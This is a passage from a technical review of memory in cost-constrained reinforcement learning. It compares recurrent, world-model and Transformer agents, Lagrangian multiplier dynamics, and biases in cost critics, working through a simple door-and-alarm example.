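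Morad and colleagues train on whole episodes instead of segments. They join the episodes end to end and reset the memory at each boundary so that nothing carries over from one episode to the next. This is practical for linear recurrent networks and other designs whose steps can be combined in any grouping, and so processed in parallel. With enough processors, the computation time grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Their method needed less experience than training on segments and reached higher rewards.

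### Restoring the memory when replaying old experience

Many agents need less data because they store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Training on a segment from the middle of an episode requires a starting memory. If that memory is blank, the network treats a quiet reading after an alarm as if it were the first reading. Training can instead load the memory vector the agent had at the time, but the network's weights have since changed, so the old vector may no longer mean the same thing. A third option is burn-in, which runs the current network over the steps before the segment to rebuild its memory and learns only from the steps that follow.

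R2D2, a widely used recurrent agent, combines the last two. Ni and colleagues (2024) ran it with stored vectors, 50 steps of burn-in and 10 steps of learning. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) uses a context of 160 steps and notes that R2D2's description leaves unclear whether gradients flow through the burn-in. If they don't, an agent with R2D2's settings can keep an alarm in memory for 60 steps but can learn to store only what it saw in the last 10.

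The length of the burn-in is worth tuning. In *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance*, Schiller, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) reduced prediction error by more than 60% in some cases by adjusting it. They predicted time series, so the gain may differ for an agent that chooses actions.

Replaying complete episodes avoids the problem, since every episode starts with a blank memory. Yang and Nguyen (2021) did this with ten episodes per update in *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control*. Their episodes had at most 200 steps, and they name long episodes as a limitation.

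### Whether actor and critic share a memory

The actor chooses actions and the critic estimates their future reward. The most reliable agent in Yang and Nguyen's tests had one actor, two critics and a slowly changing copy of each critic, and each of the five had its own recurrent network. Sharing recurrent networks reduced their number from five to two and halved the recurrent computation, with similar rewards. The shared memory learned only from the critics' errors. Yang and Nguyen reasoned that critics need a richer memory than the actor because they have to value every action, while the actor needs only the best one.

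Sharing the memory also made the two critics agree more closely and give higher estimates. Such agents train on the lower of the two critics' estimates to guard against overestimation, but this has little effect when the estimates are almost equal. Estimates of future cost could fail in the same way, because both will be too low if a shared memory no longer records the alarm.

### Extra training signals and guided attention

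Rewards are often too rare for a network to learn from them what to remember. Ni and colleagues (2024) therefore trained R2D2 to also predict either the next observation or its own next memory vector. On 20 grid worlds where only success earned a reward, both versions learned faster than plain R2D2, and predicting the observation worked best.

Training a network to predict its own memory risks producing a memory that never changes, since such a memory is perfectly predictable. Using a slowly updated copy of the network to produce the target reduced this risk, because learning could not simply make the target easier. Predicting the memory worked better than predicting observations when the observations contained noise. On fully visible robot tasks with up to 256 irrelevant random inputs, agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted the memory.

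At the door, the next reading will be an alarm with probability 22% after two quiet readings and 38% after an alarm and a quiet one. Predicting this reading teaches the agent to remember the earlier alarm in every episode, even when it never crosses. But if the agent walks down a blank corridor after the readings, the next observation doesn't depend on the alarm, so predicting it doesn't teach the agent to remember the alarm. Predicting cost, as Hogewind and colleagues do, could teach this, but only if costs occur often enough to learn from.

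Attention also has to learn which past steps are relevant, because it initially treats them all about equally. In *Learning to Focus*, De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025) added two kinds of guidance to UniZero, an agent that plans with a Transformer world model. One learns a hard limit on how far back each part of the attention can reach. The other adds a bell-shaped preference for steps around a learned distance. They trained the agent on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps each. The table gives the mean score on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

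| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| UniZero with ordinary attention | 0.13 |
| With learned hard limits | 0.095 |
| With bell-shaped preferences | 0.23 |
| With both | 0.00 |
| MuZero, an older agent with a recurrent world model | 0.44 |

The hard limits often cut off useful steps or let in irrelevant ones. The bell-shaped preference improved on ordinary attention, but MuZero still scored almost twice as much. The results also don't support using such preferences for long memories, because the training sequences had only 10 steps. The preference starts out centred six positions back with a width of one. At that setting, an observation 12 positions back gets about 15 billionths of the weight of an equally relevant one at the centre, so an early alarm would have almost no influence. The agent can learn a wider preference, but in Pong a starting width of three scored −15.1, compared with −7.9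 for a width of one.

### Copying an expert that sees the hidden state

A simulator contains the hidden state, and developers can use that privileged information in training even though the deployed agent won't have it. The most common method is expert distillation, in which developers train an expert that sees the state, then train an agent that sees only observations to choose the same actions. In behaviour cloning, the agent learns from recordings of the expert. In DAgger, the agent acts and the expert supplies the action it would have chosen in each situation.

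Song and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning on their three simulated walking tasks, in which the agent normally saw the last three images. Without randomness in the movement, DAgger performed best on every task and took less computing time than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the expert. Behaviour cloning did about as well as DAgger on the easiest task but worse on the two harder ones.

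They then added random noise to the motors. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. Giving the agent more images did not help DAgger. It sometimes helped reinforcement learning, but training took longer.

Their theory explains this with a model in which each observation identifies the hidden state, except that with probability *δ* it may be misleading. If the state changes predictably, evidence accumulates and the agent soon knows almost everything the expert knows. For an agent that copies the expert with a window of *L* steps, in a task with *H* steps, *S* states and a total reward between 0 and 1, the loss is at most of the order of

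$$\delta+H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

The first term comes mostly from the early steps, when the agent has seen little. The second shrinks as the window grows, provided *δ* is below 1/8. With *δ* at 1%, each extra step in the window multiplies this term by 0.28. The sensor at the door has a *δ* of 20%, so the bound gives no guarantee for it.

If the state changes randomly, old observations lose their value and each new one can mislead the agent again. In the worst case, no window lets the agent reproduce the expert's behaviour, and the mismatch grows in proportion to *δH* until it reaches its maximum. Reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour given what the agent can see, rather than trying to reproduce an expert's.

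Copying an expert trained with more noise than the agent will face in deployment sometimes produced a better agent than copying one trained at the deployment noise level. Song and colleagues set the motor noise to 0.2 and copied experts trained with noise between 0.1 and 0.5. Some experts trained above 0.2 produced better agents than the expert trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. They attribute this to noise teaching an expert to act similarly in similar states, so that an agent that confuses two such states loses less. The benefit disappeared when the movement had no randomness.

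### Why copying does not teach the agent to wait

At the door, the two states that the agent confuses require opposite actions. An expert that sees the machine crosses at once if it is off and stays out if it is live. The expert never takes a second reading, because it already knows the machine's state. Suppose the agent starts with one reading and copies the expert perfectly, choosing each action as often as the expert does after that reading.

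| First reading | How often | Risk that the machine is live | How often the agent crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 62% | 9.7% | 90% |
| Alarm | 38% | 63% | 37% |

The agent and the expert both cross in 70% of episodes. The expert never crosses while the machine is live, but the agent does so in 14% of episodes, or one in five of its crossings. If the agent instead always picks the expert's most frequent action, it crosses after one quiet reading rather than waiting for a second, and its rate of crossing while the machine is live is still almost twice the 5% limit.

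More data can't teach the agent to take another reading, because it already copies the expert perfectly and the expert never takes one. DAgger doesn't help either, because whatever the agent has seen, the expert always recommends crossing or staying out. An expert trained with motor noise also sees the machine, so it has no reason to wait. Song and colleagues acknowledge that distillation cannot encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information, and they did not study tasks that require such actions.

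One remedy is to copy an expert that receives the same readings as the agent but computes the exact belief from a known model. That expert would wait, so the agent learns to wait by copying it. Another is the asymmetric actor-critic, in which only the critic sees the hidden state. The actor learns from the results of its actions, so it can learn to take a second reading when that prevents a dangerous crossing.

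An agent that learns from outcomes can learn to wait, but it won't necessarily do so. Yang and Nguyen tested this without privileged information, using a simulated robot finger that must feel for two bumps and then push the right one. The finger has to stay soft while it searches, because moving a bump ends the episode. None of their three algorithms solved the task reliably. Some training runs succeeded, but others solved only one or two of the three possible arrangements of the bumps, probably because the agents seldom found the whole sequence of actions by chance.

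## Training a memory agent to keep a cost limit

An agent that learns from results has an incentive to take a second reading only if training penalizes dangerous crossings. Most researchers apply this penalty with the Lagrangian method. Zaccaria and colleagues use it with a lowered cost limit to train their window agent.

### How the Lagrangian method works

The method replaces the constrained problem with a single quantity to maximise:

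$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

Here *J* with the subscripts *r* and *c* is the average total reward and cost of the policy *π*, *d* is the cost limit, and *η* is a step size. The Lagrange multiplier *λ* acts as the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts and records its observations, actions, rewards and costs.
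2. The reward critic and the cost critic learn from these records to predict the future reward and the future cost of each action.
3. The actor shifts towards actions for which the predicted reward minus *λ* times the predicted cost is high.
4. The multiplier rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cost critic works like the reward critic, except that the actor moves away from actions with a higher cost than usual.

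Suppose the agent at the door always takes two readings, earns 1 for crossing, and has an average cost limit of 0.05. Crossing at risk *p* is worth 1 − *λp*, so the agent crosses whenever the risk is below 1/*λ*.

| Multiplier | The agent crosses | Episodes with a crossing | Average cost | The multiplier then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.15 | Always | 100% | 0.300 | Rises |
| 1.15 to 3.33 | Unless both readings are alarms | 78% | 0.108 | Rises |
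| 3.33 to 38 | Only after two quiet readings | 46% | 0.012 | Falls |
| Above 38 | Never | 0% | 0 | Falls |

The multiplier therefore eventually oscillates around 3.33. Over many updates, the agent crosses after mixed readings about 40% of the time, which matches the optimal randomised policy. But an engineer who stops training gets one of two fixed policies, one of which has more than twice the permitted cost.

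A neural network's policy changes more gradually, but it can swing in the same way. *CSPO* (2026) illustrates on a toy problem how standard updates overshoot and oscillate where a small change to the policy has a large effect on the cost. The method scales the correction by how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) sets the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule in engineering. The controller responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the trend, which reduces overshoot.

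### Where the memory enters

Like the actor, both critics need memory, because they have to predict what follows from an action when the current observation leaves out part of the state. In the door example, crossing earns a reward of 1 whether the machine is live or off, so only the cost trains the network to remember a reading.

Suppose the actor remembers both readings but the cost critic receives only the latest one. The critic then predicts a cost of 9.7% for crossing after a quiet reading, whether or not an alarm came before it. Because the actor gets the same estimate in both cases, it never learns to use the first reading and behaves like an agent with no memory.

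That agent can still meet the limit by crossing in 83% of the episodes that end in a quiet reading, which brings its average cost to exactly 0.05. It crosses in 52% of all episodes, compared with 59% for an agent whose actor and critics all remember. With a limit on the average cost, an agent that forgets therefore loses reward but still meets the limit, provided that the multiplier follows the true cost. The loss grows as the limit gets stricter. At a limit of 0.012, the agent that remembers crosses in 46% of episodes and the one that forgets crosses in 12%.

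Engineers commonly add memory by putting a recurrent network in front of the actor and the critics. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) does this for a simulated driving agent. It adds an LSTM to a constrained version of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the actor for varying its choices so that it keeps exploring.

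### Early tests of memory under a cost limit

*Safe reinforcement learning in long-horizon partially observable environments* (Kovács, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is one of the earliest direct tests of this approach. It adds a limit on episode cost to soft actor-critic and compares feedforward networks, which have no recurrent memory, with LSTMs, GRUs and attention for both the policy and the value estimates. Kovács built four simulated environments in which the experimenter can set how far back the relevant information lies.

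The feedforward agent did well when only up to a few tens of steps mattered. The recurrent and attention agents did better over longer horizons, when the order of events mattered and looking back to a fixed position was not enough. Safety was hard to maintain where reward and cost were correlated, as they are at the door, because the agent must accept some risk to earn any reward. Strict cost limits usually led to a poor policy and no exploration, which in some environments raised the cost in the long run.

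The agent may stop exploring partly because of how the multiplier is updated. At the door, an untrained agent that always crosses has an average cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.25 times the step size at each update. Once the agent stops crossing, the multiplier falls by only 0.05 times the step size. With a limit of 0.005 it falls a tenth as fast, and with a limit of zero it never falls. While the agent stays outside, it has no crossings to teach it how useful the earlier reading is. A strict limit can therefore prevent the agent from learning to use the memory it needs to meet that limit.

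Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, tried to avoid the multiplier altogether. Their main test with hidden information used a 16 × 16 grid with eight obstacles that move at random. The agent sees only a moving window of 5 × 8 squares, must reach a destination, and has to hit obstacles fewer than ten times. The agent combines three components:

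- A Transformer of the GTrXL type gives it memory and learns how far back to look.
- A Lyapunov function, a tool from the theory of stable systems, gives each state an allowance that starts at or below the cost limit. On average, the cost of a step plus the allowance at the next state may not exceed the present allowance.
- An ensemble of networks estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation, and how uncertain that estimate is. The agent picks the action with the lowest combined score.

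The agent reached a safe policy with a high reward. SDQN, which has the same kind of Lyapunov limit but no memory, became safe only at the end of training, and two Lagrangian methods never did. Jeddi and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to memory, but the experiment cannot support this, because their agent differs from SDQN in its violation estimates as well as its Transformer. They also didn't test a recurrent agent, so the result doesn't show that attention was better than a simpler memory.

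In another of their experiments, the obstacles were fixed and the agent saw a picture of the entire map, so nothing relevant was hidden, yet it still beat SDQN. Memory is unlikely to explain that advantage, and whatever caused it may also have helped on the partially observable grid. The scoring rule is also puzzling, because they call it risk-averse but report a weight of −2,000 on uncertainty. The agent minimises this score, so the rule would favour uncertain actions unless the minus sign is a misprint.

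### Learned world models

A world model learns from every observation, even when costs are rare, so more recent work often uses its internal state as the agent's memory.

Hogewind and colleagues built such an agent, Safe SLAC, for robots that rely on camera images. At each step, the model combines its previous internal state, the last action and the new 64 × 64 image into a new state of 232 numbers. The actor, the reward critics and the cost critic all receive this state, so they can all use any information it retains about a hazard.

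For other designers, the most useful finding is that the cost critic's estimates can be too biased to set the multiplier. Earlier work with visible states had used those estimates, but in these tasks their bias kept the agent from learning a safe policy, and standard corrections didn't help. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the bias to the strong partial observability, to training on old experience and to the critic learning from its own next estimate. They set the multiplier from the measured total cost of each training episode instead. If a critic estimates half the true cost, a multiplier set from its estimates settles where the true cost is twice the limit. A multiplier set from the measured cost keeps rising until the true cost is within the limit, although the actor still learns from the faulty critic.

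In tests on six simulated navigation tasks, with three training runs each, Safe SLAC met the cost limit of 25 per episode on nearly all tasks and earned rewards comparable to those of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent. LAMBDA trains its critics on the worst cost it finds among several sampled models, so it stays well below the limit and earns less reward than it could. On one goal-reaching task, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA's reward, then continued to improve. On another task, a million steps took Safe SLAC 10 hours and 14 minutes of computing time, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA.

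On a task with a four-legged robot, the average cost was slightly over the limit. Tripling the multiplier's step size made the agent significantly safer but lowered the reward. In a box-pushing task, the agent was safe but made little progress. The box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it, so the robot must rely entirely on its memory of its surroundings. The model trained on segments of only 10 steps, which may have been too short to teach it to keep such a memory.

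*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden facts about the surroundings, available in a simulator, as privileged information during training. It trains two recurrent world models side by side, one on camera images and the other on facts such as the positions of hazards and the robot's velocity. Training also pulls the image model's state towards a state computed from both the image and the hidden facts, so that the image model learns to infer what the images don't show. The reward and cost predictors and both critics also use the hidden facts. After training, only the image model and the actor remain.

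The critics receive the image model's state as well as the hidden facts, and they need both. At the door after the first reading, a critic can't predict whether the agent will later cross just from the fact that the machine is live, because that depends on the readings the agent remembers.

PIGDreamer uses an augmented Lagrangian to keep its cost within the limit. This method subtracts *λ* times the excess cost and also a term that grows with the square of the excess, so large violations weigh more heavily. The table compares its average results on three tasks with simulated walking robots with those of other agents that use the same kind of world model.

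| Agent | How it uses hidden facts in training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | Not at all | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Distillation | Copies an expert that sees them | 1.08 | 11.87 |
| Informed Dreamer | Learns to reconstruct them from its own state | 3.27 | 4.43 |
| Scaffolder | Gives them to critics, predictors and an extra exploring actor | 3.38 | 4.67 |
| PIGDreamer | Aligns the image model's state, and informs critics and predictors | 10.68 | 4.59 |

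PIGDreamer earned more than twice SafeDreamer's reward at a similar cost, but training took 28% longer. Copying an expert gave the lowest reward and the highest cost, as expected when the expert relies on facts that the agent cannot recover. Most of PIGDreamer's average cost comes from one task with a humanoid robot, where its cost was 10.56 and its reward was 2.09. On the task with an ant-like robot and fixed hazards, its reward was 14.18, compared with SafeDreamer's 2.54, and the cost stayed close to 1.

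PIGDreamer's safety results are less consistent than Huang and colleagues' summary of "near-zero-cost performance". They set its cost limit to 2. For one driving task, they report average costs of 0.43, 0.93 and 4.2 in different comparisons. The 4.2 comes from a comparison on four tasks, where three exceed the limit and the average across all four is 6.0. They don't explain why the three figures for the driving task differ.

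Their comparison with Safe SLAC is also weak. They report that Safe SLAC failed on two tasks and often broke the cost limit, but they ran it with a limit of 2 instead of 25. They also used a multiplier step size of 0.0002. Hogewind and colleagues list this value in their settings but call 0.000002 the default in their text, and they found the method sensitive to the step size.

Huang and colleagues also argue from theory that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. They prove that values computed from the hidden state, assuming the best action in each state, are at least as high as values computed from the belief. They extend this result to cost, but the proof assumes that the best action maximises the value, and a safe agent doesn't maximise cost. At the door, an agent that saw the machine would cross at zero cost, whereas the best agent with two readings has an average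 cost of 0.05. Planning as if the agent could see the machine therefore underestimates the cost. The algorithm avoids this error because its critics estimate the results of the actor's own choices.

### Transformers that receive a cost budget

The methods described so far build one limit into the trained policy, so changing the limit usually requires retraining. Another approach gives a Transformer the remaining budget as an input and varies that budget during training. The operator can then choose the limit at deployment. The system tracks the running total, so the agent doesn't have to use its memory for it.

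*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that adapt to a new task without changing their weights. Such an agent reads the record of its earlier episodes in the task, including the rewards and costs, and uses it to choose actions. In the paper's simplest environment, a robot crosses a 9 × 9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles to reach a hidden goal. It sees only its own position, and it discovers an obstacle by stepping on it, at a cost of 1. An agent that remembers each collision can avoid that obstacle afterwards, rather than risk hitting it again in every episode.

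The requirement is that the average cost of every episode, including the early ones, stays within the budget *d*. A separate multiplier for each episode would match this requirement, but training updates the multipliers of later episodes less often, which makes it unstable. Their method, SCARED, uses one multiplier driven by the worst episode:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,\max_k\big(J_c^{(k)}-d\big)\Big)$$

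Here *k* is the episode number. The penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the budget, so one bad episode doesn't make the agent more cautious in the others. Moeini and colleagues prove that if these updates leave a policy and multiplier unchanged, the two solve the constrained problem, but they don't prove that training reaches such a point. In practice, the algorithm uses the cost of individual sampled episodes instead of averages, which is stricter because a single unlucky episode raises the multiplier.

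The SCARED agent trained with obstacles and goals near the centre of the map and was tested with both near the edges. In five environments, its reward rose and its cost fell as it gathered episodes. Its reward also rose with the cost budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. A method that imitates recorded learning histories was competitive on the grid, but its cost did not fall with experience in the continuous navigation tasks. Two methods that update their weights on each new task also failed to reduce violations reliably.

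Offline methods go further and learn only from recorded episodes, which suits settings where exploration would be dangerous. The Constrained Decision Transformer, an early example, is a Decision Transformer that also receives a remaining budget. It reads the last few states and actions and imitates what the recorded agent did next. Imitation also reproduces unsafe behaviour in the data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by adding two critics. Their training loss is

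$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}-\alpha_1 Q_r+\alpha_2 Q_c$$

where the critics *Q* estimate the future reward and cost of the action that the Transformer proposes, and the weights *α* set their influence. At deployment, the Transformer proposes several actions for different target rewards. The system discards those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget and takes the one with the highest estimated reward.

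They tested this method, QPT, on 38 tasks. The table shows average reward and cost, scaled so that a reward of 1 is the highest recorded for the task and a cost of 1 is the limit.

| Tasks | QPT: reward, cost | Constrained Decision Transformer: reward, cost | Imitating only safe episodes: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 robot tasks in Safety-Gymnasium | 0.42, 0.69 | 0.51, 2.73 | 0.36, 0.74 |
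| 8 robot tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.61, 0.95 | 0.58, 0.44 |
| 9 driving tasks in MetaDrive | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.36, 0.13 |

QPT was the only method that kept the cost below the limit on every task. However, for each method, Hu and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit in evaluation. This favours configurations that happened to land just below the limit, and 13 of QPT's 38 costs lie between 0.90 and 0.99. In two car tasks, QPT met the limit but failed at the task, earning less than the lowest recorded reward.

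On a simulated hopping robot, the Transformer without any of the additions had a cost of 1.49, which is over the limit, and a reward of only 0.04. Adding recorded safe episodes relabeled with new, unreachable targets lowered the cost to 0.65 and raised the reward to 0.54. Adding both critics and the selection of actions as well brought the cost to 0.45 and the reward to 0.88. The reward critic alone raised the cost to 0.99, and the cost critic alone lowered the reward to 0.15, so the two critics have to balance each other.

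### Experiments that change only the memory

Finding out what memory contributed takes a comparison in which everything else stays the same, and few of these studies include one.

Kovács came closest by changing the network within a single algorithm. On one task, Hogewind and colleagues gave the actor either the world model's state or a short stretch of recent images and actions. Both agents ended up safe, but the one with the world model's state earned more reward. The door example predicts this pattern when training enforces a limit on average cost.

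Huang and colleagues removed the step that aligns the image model's state with the hidden facts, but kept the informed critics and predictors. The agent then did only slightly better than one with no privileged information, so most of PIGDreamer's advantage came from teaching the actor's memory what to represent rather than from better estimates of reward and cost. In a task with moving objects, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer. Neither did an agent that received the hidden facts directly, which suggests that better memory of those facts would not have improved its decisions.

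In the grid with hidden obstacles, Moeini and colleagues varied how many steps of history SCARED could read. Training covers 50 episodes of at most 30 steps, so a context of 1,500 steps holds everything and a context of 150 holds as few as five episodes. SCARED did poorly with short contexts and better with long ones, while the imitation method did better with short ones. Moeini and colleagues suggest that an agent can connect outcomes with distant causes more easily when it tries actions itself than when it learns from recorded data. They didn't test a recurrent network in SCARED's place, so the results are evidence for a long memory but not for attention.

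The results from offline Transformers provide the least evidence about memory. QPT's Transformer reads recent history, but its critics receive only the current state and action. If the current state left out an earlier alarm, the check on the remaining budget would miss it. Hu and colleagues also kept the history length fixed when they tested the separate components, so their results don't show whether the agent needs history on these tasks.

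The most informative experiment still missing would compare giving memory to the actor alone, to the cost critic alone and to both, within the same algorithm. In the door example, memory in only one of them gives no benefit, but no study covered here tests whether this holds for trained networks. A comparison of agents with and without memory at several cost limits is also missing, and it matters because a loose limit can hide most of the difference. The tasks also need warnings that affect the cost but not the reward. Otherwise, an agent may remember them because they help it reach the goal.

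Such experiments also need the multiplier tuned separately for each kind of memory, because changing only its step size affected how safe Safe SLAC was on the four-legged robot.

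## Checking whether the safety estimate can be trusted

A cost critic's estimate guides the actor during training, and many systems keep using such an estimate after deployment to decide which actions to allow. The estimate can match the true cost on average and still be wrong for the few histories where a mistake does harm. Long histories make this more likely, because the memory can lose more information and each dangerous history appears less often in the training data.

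### How a forgotten reading corrupts earlier estimates

When two histories with different risks produce the same memory vector, the critic has to give both the same estimate. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this state aliasing and traces it to observations that don't reveal the difference, a model that discards the difference during compression, or a model that combines the history incorrectly.

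The error also spreads to earlier steps, because a critic usually learns from its own predictions. Its target for one step is the cost of that step plus its estimate for the next. Suppose the agent at the door takes two readings, crosses whenever the second is quiet, and remembers only the latest reading. As before, its critic estimates a cost of 9.7% after any quiet second reading.

Right after a first alarm, the memory has lost no information. The machine is live with probability 63%, and a live machine gives a quiet second reading 20% of the time, so the expected cost is 12.6%. But the critic multiplies the 42% probability of a quiet second reading by the 9.7% cost it estimates after such a reading, which gives 4.1%.

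| First reading | True expected cost | Cost the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Quiet | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| Average over all episodes | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The critic understates the danger after an alarm by a factor of three, and comparing the two averages would not reveal it.

A critic that learned from the measured cost of whole episodes would learn the true values. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) turns this difference into a test. It compares an estimate that relies on the critic's prediction after every step with one that uses only the outcomes of whole episodes. The two estimates always agree in fully observable environments and almost always differ in a broad class of partially observable ones. The paper applies the test to reward, but the door example shows that it works for cost too.

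Adding memory does not automatically repair such a critic. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem in which the agent sees one quantity, which both the agent and a hidden quantity push. The best rule that uses only the current observation has a control cost 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. Standard learning moves towards a rule whose control cost is 35% higher than that best rule's, because the critic attributes the effects of the hidden quantity to the visible one. The critic's value estimate curves 15 times too sharply.

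Gözel then trained neural networks on the same problem, with five runs per setting. Giving them the last 32 observations made almost no difference. Adding up measured costs over about 80 steps instead of 10 before relying on the critic's estimate lowered the median cost from 0.32 to 0.23, close to the 0.22 of the best memoryless rule. In an earlier implementation, agents with the 32 observations reached that rule even with the short horizon, so whether memory helps depends partly on the software. The cost here is the quantity the agent minimises, not a separate safety limit.

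### Why learned costs tend to be too low

When an actor picks actions to reduce estimated cost, noise in the critic makes the estimates it uses too low on average. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by 0.04, up or down with equal probability. The actor picks the action with the lower estimate, which is 0.06 in three cases out of four and averages 0.08. The critic's next target is computed from that estimate, so it is also too low on average.

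Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this bias in a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, which trains on stored experience. The critic's estimate was far below the average cost over 100 episodes run with the current policy. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, used 1,000 episodes per comparison and found the same bias in two methods that learn only from their current policy's data.

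Such errors do more damage in a cost critic than in a reward critic. Wu and colleagues explain that a reward estimate is useful as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but training compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. An estimate that is too low can therefore reduce the multiplier while the agent is violating the limit. Hogewind and colleagues avoided this problem by using measured costs. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same comparison between the two critics for agents that learn only from recorded data.

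Most remedies raise the cost estimate. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and add a multiple of the standard deviation to their average prediction. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, have each critic predict a range of possible costs and discard the lowest predictions. They acknowledge that their limit on exploration cost does not work well while the critics are inaccurate, especially early in training.

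Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states the agent has visited and add a cost to states that resemble them. They adjust the added cost by comparing the critic's estimates with measured costs. Adding a constant instead lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

These remedies correct for noise but not for forgotten observations. If five critics all receive a memory that holds only the latest reading, they all make the same mistake after an alarm followed by a quiet reading. Their estimates are almost identical, so the standard deviation adds almost nothing.

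Critics can also be wrong about actions that were rare in their training data. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, point out that safety critics usually learn from the actions of a cautious backup policy but are used to evaluate those of the ordinary policy. They trained a critic on data from both policies and used it in a filter that adjusts actions instead of replacing them. With this filter, a robot arm completed its task safely in 80% of trials, compared with 38% for the usual filter. They changed several things at once, so the gain does not measure the effect of the data alone.

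### When the sensors do not show the danger

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied robots whose sensors don't measure the quantity that determines safety. In one task, a robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hot plate and must keep the wax from exceeding 72°C. The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images. Each model had a safety filter made up of a critic that predicts overheating and a fallback policy that takes over when the critic predicts it. The robot's ordinary policy leaves the pan on the plate, so only the filter can prevent overheating.

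The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter that had only colour images failed in 85% of its 20 trials. On average, the colour-only filter stepped in when the wax was cooler than when the infrared filter did, but its fallback policy then usually left the pan on the plate, so reacting too late does not fully explain the failures. In a recorded lift that Kim and colleagues examined, the colour-only model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would cause overheating.

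In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The filter that used only colour images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot region, where it overheated without ever appearing burnt.

In the other task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and must not spill any rice. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake for only one sequence.

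Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the model cannot determine whether the limit is already broken. The rice problem is a prediction gap, because the model can detect a spill once it happens but cannot predict it without information on whether the bottle is full.

### Testing for the two gaps

The test for an estimation gap measures how much an observation *X* reduces uncertainty about the safety label *Y*:

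$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the label before the observation, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the entropy that remains afterwards. Their difference, *I*, is the mutual information. A score of 0 means the observation gives no information about safety, and 1 means it determines the safety label. Kim and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the score by training a simple classifier on the model's encoding of each observation.

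| Task and sensor | Score | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 87% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 97% |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 99% |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 84% |

Accuracy alone would have been misleading for the wax, because a classifier can be right 87% of the time by calling nearly everything safe. When safe and unsafe cases counted equally, the colour classifier's accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

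The score also doesn't measure the prediction gap. In the rice task, colour scores 0.962 because it shows spilled rice, while touch scores only 0.221, although touch is what makes spills predictable. Kim and colleagues therefore add a test that compares the model's safety predictions 16 steps ahead with what happened. On the rice task, the models with and without touch both did well overall, but when they disagreed, the one with touch was right about three times as often.

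### What the remedies cost in caution

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that receives only colour images but must also reconstruct the infrared images during training. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. The model's encoding scored only 0.15, no better than before. The filter had learned that lifting helps, but it still could not estimate how hot the wax was.

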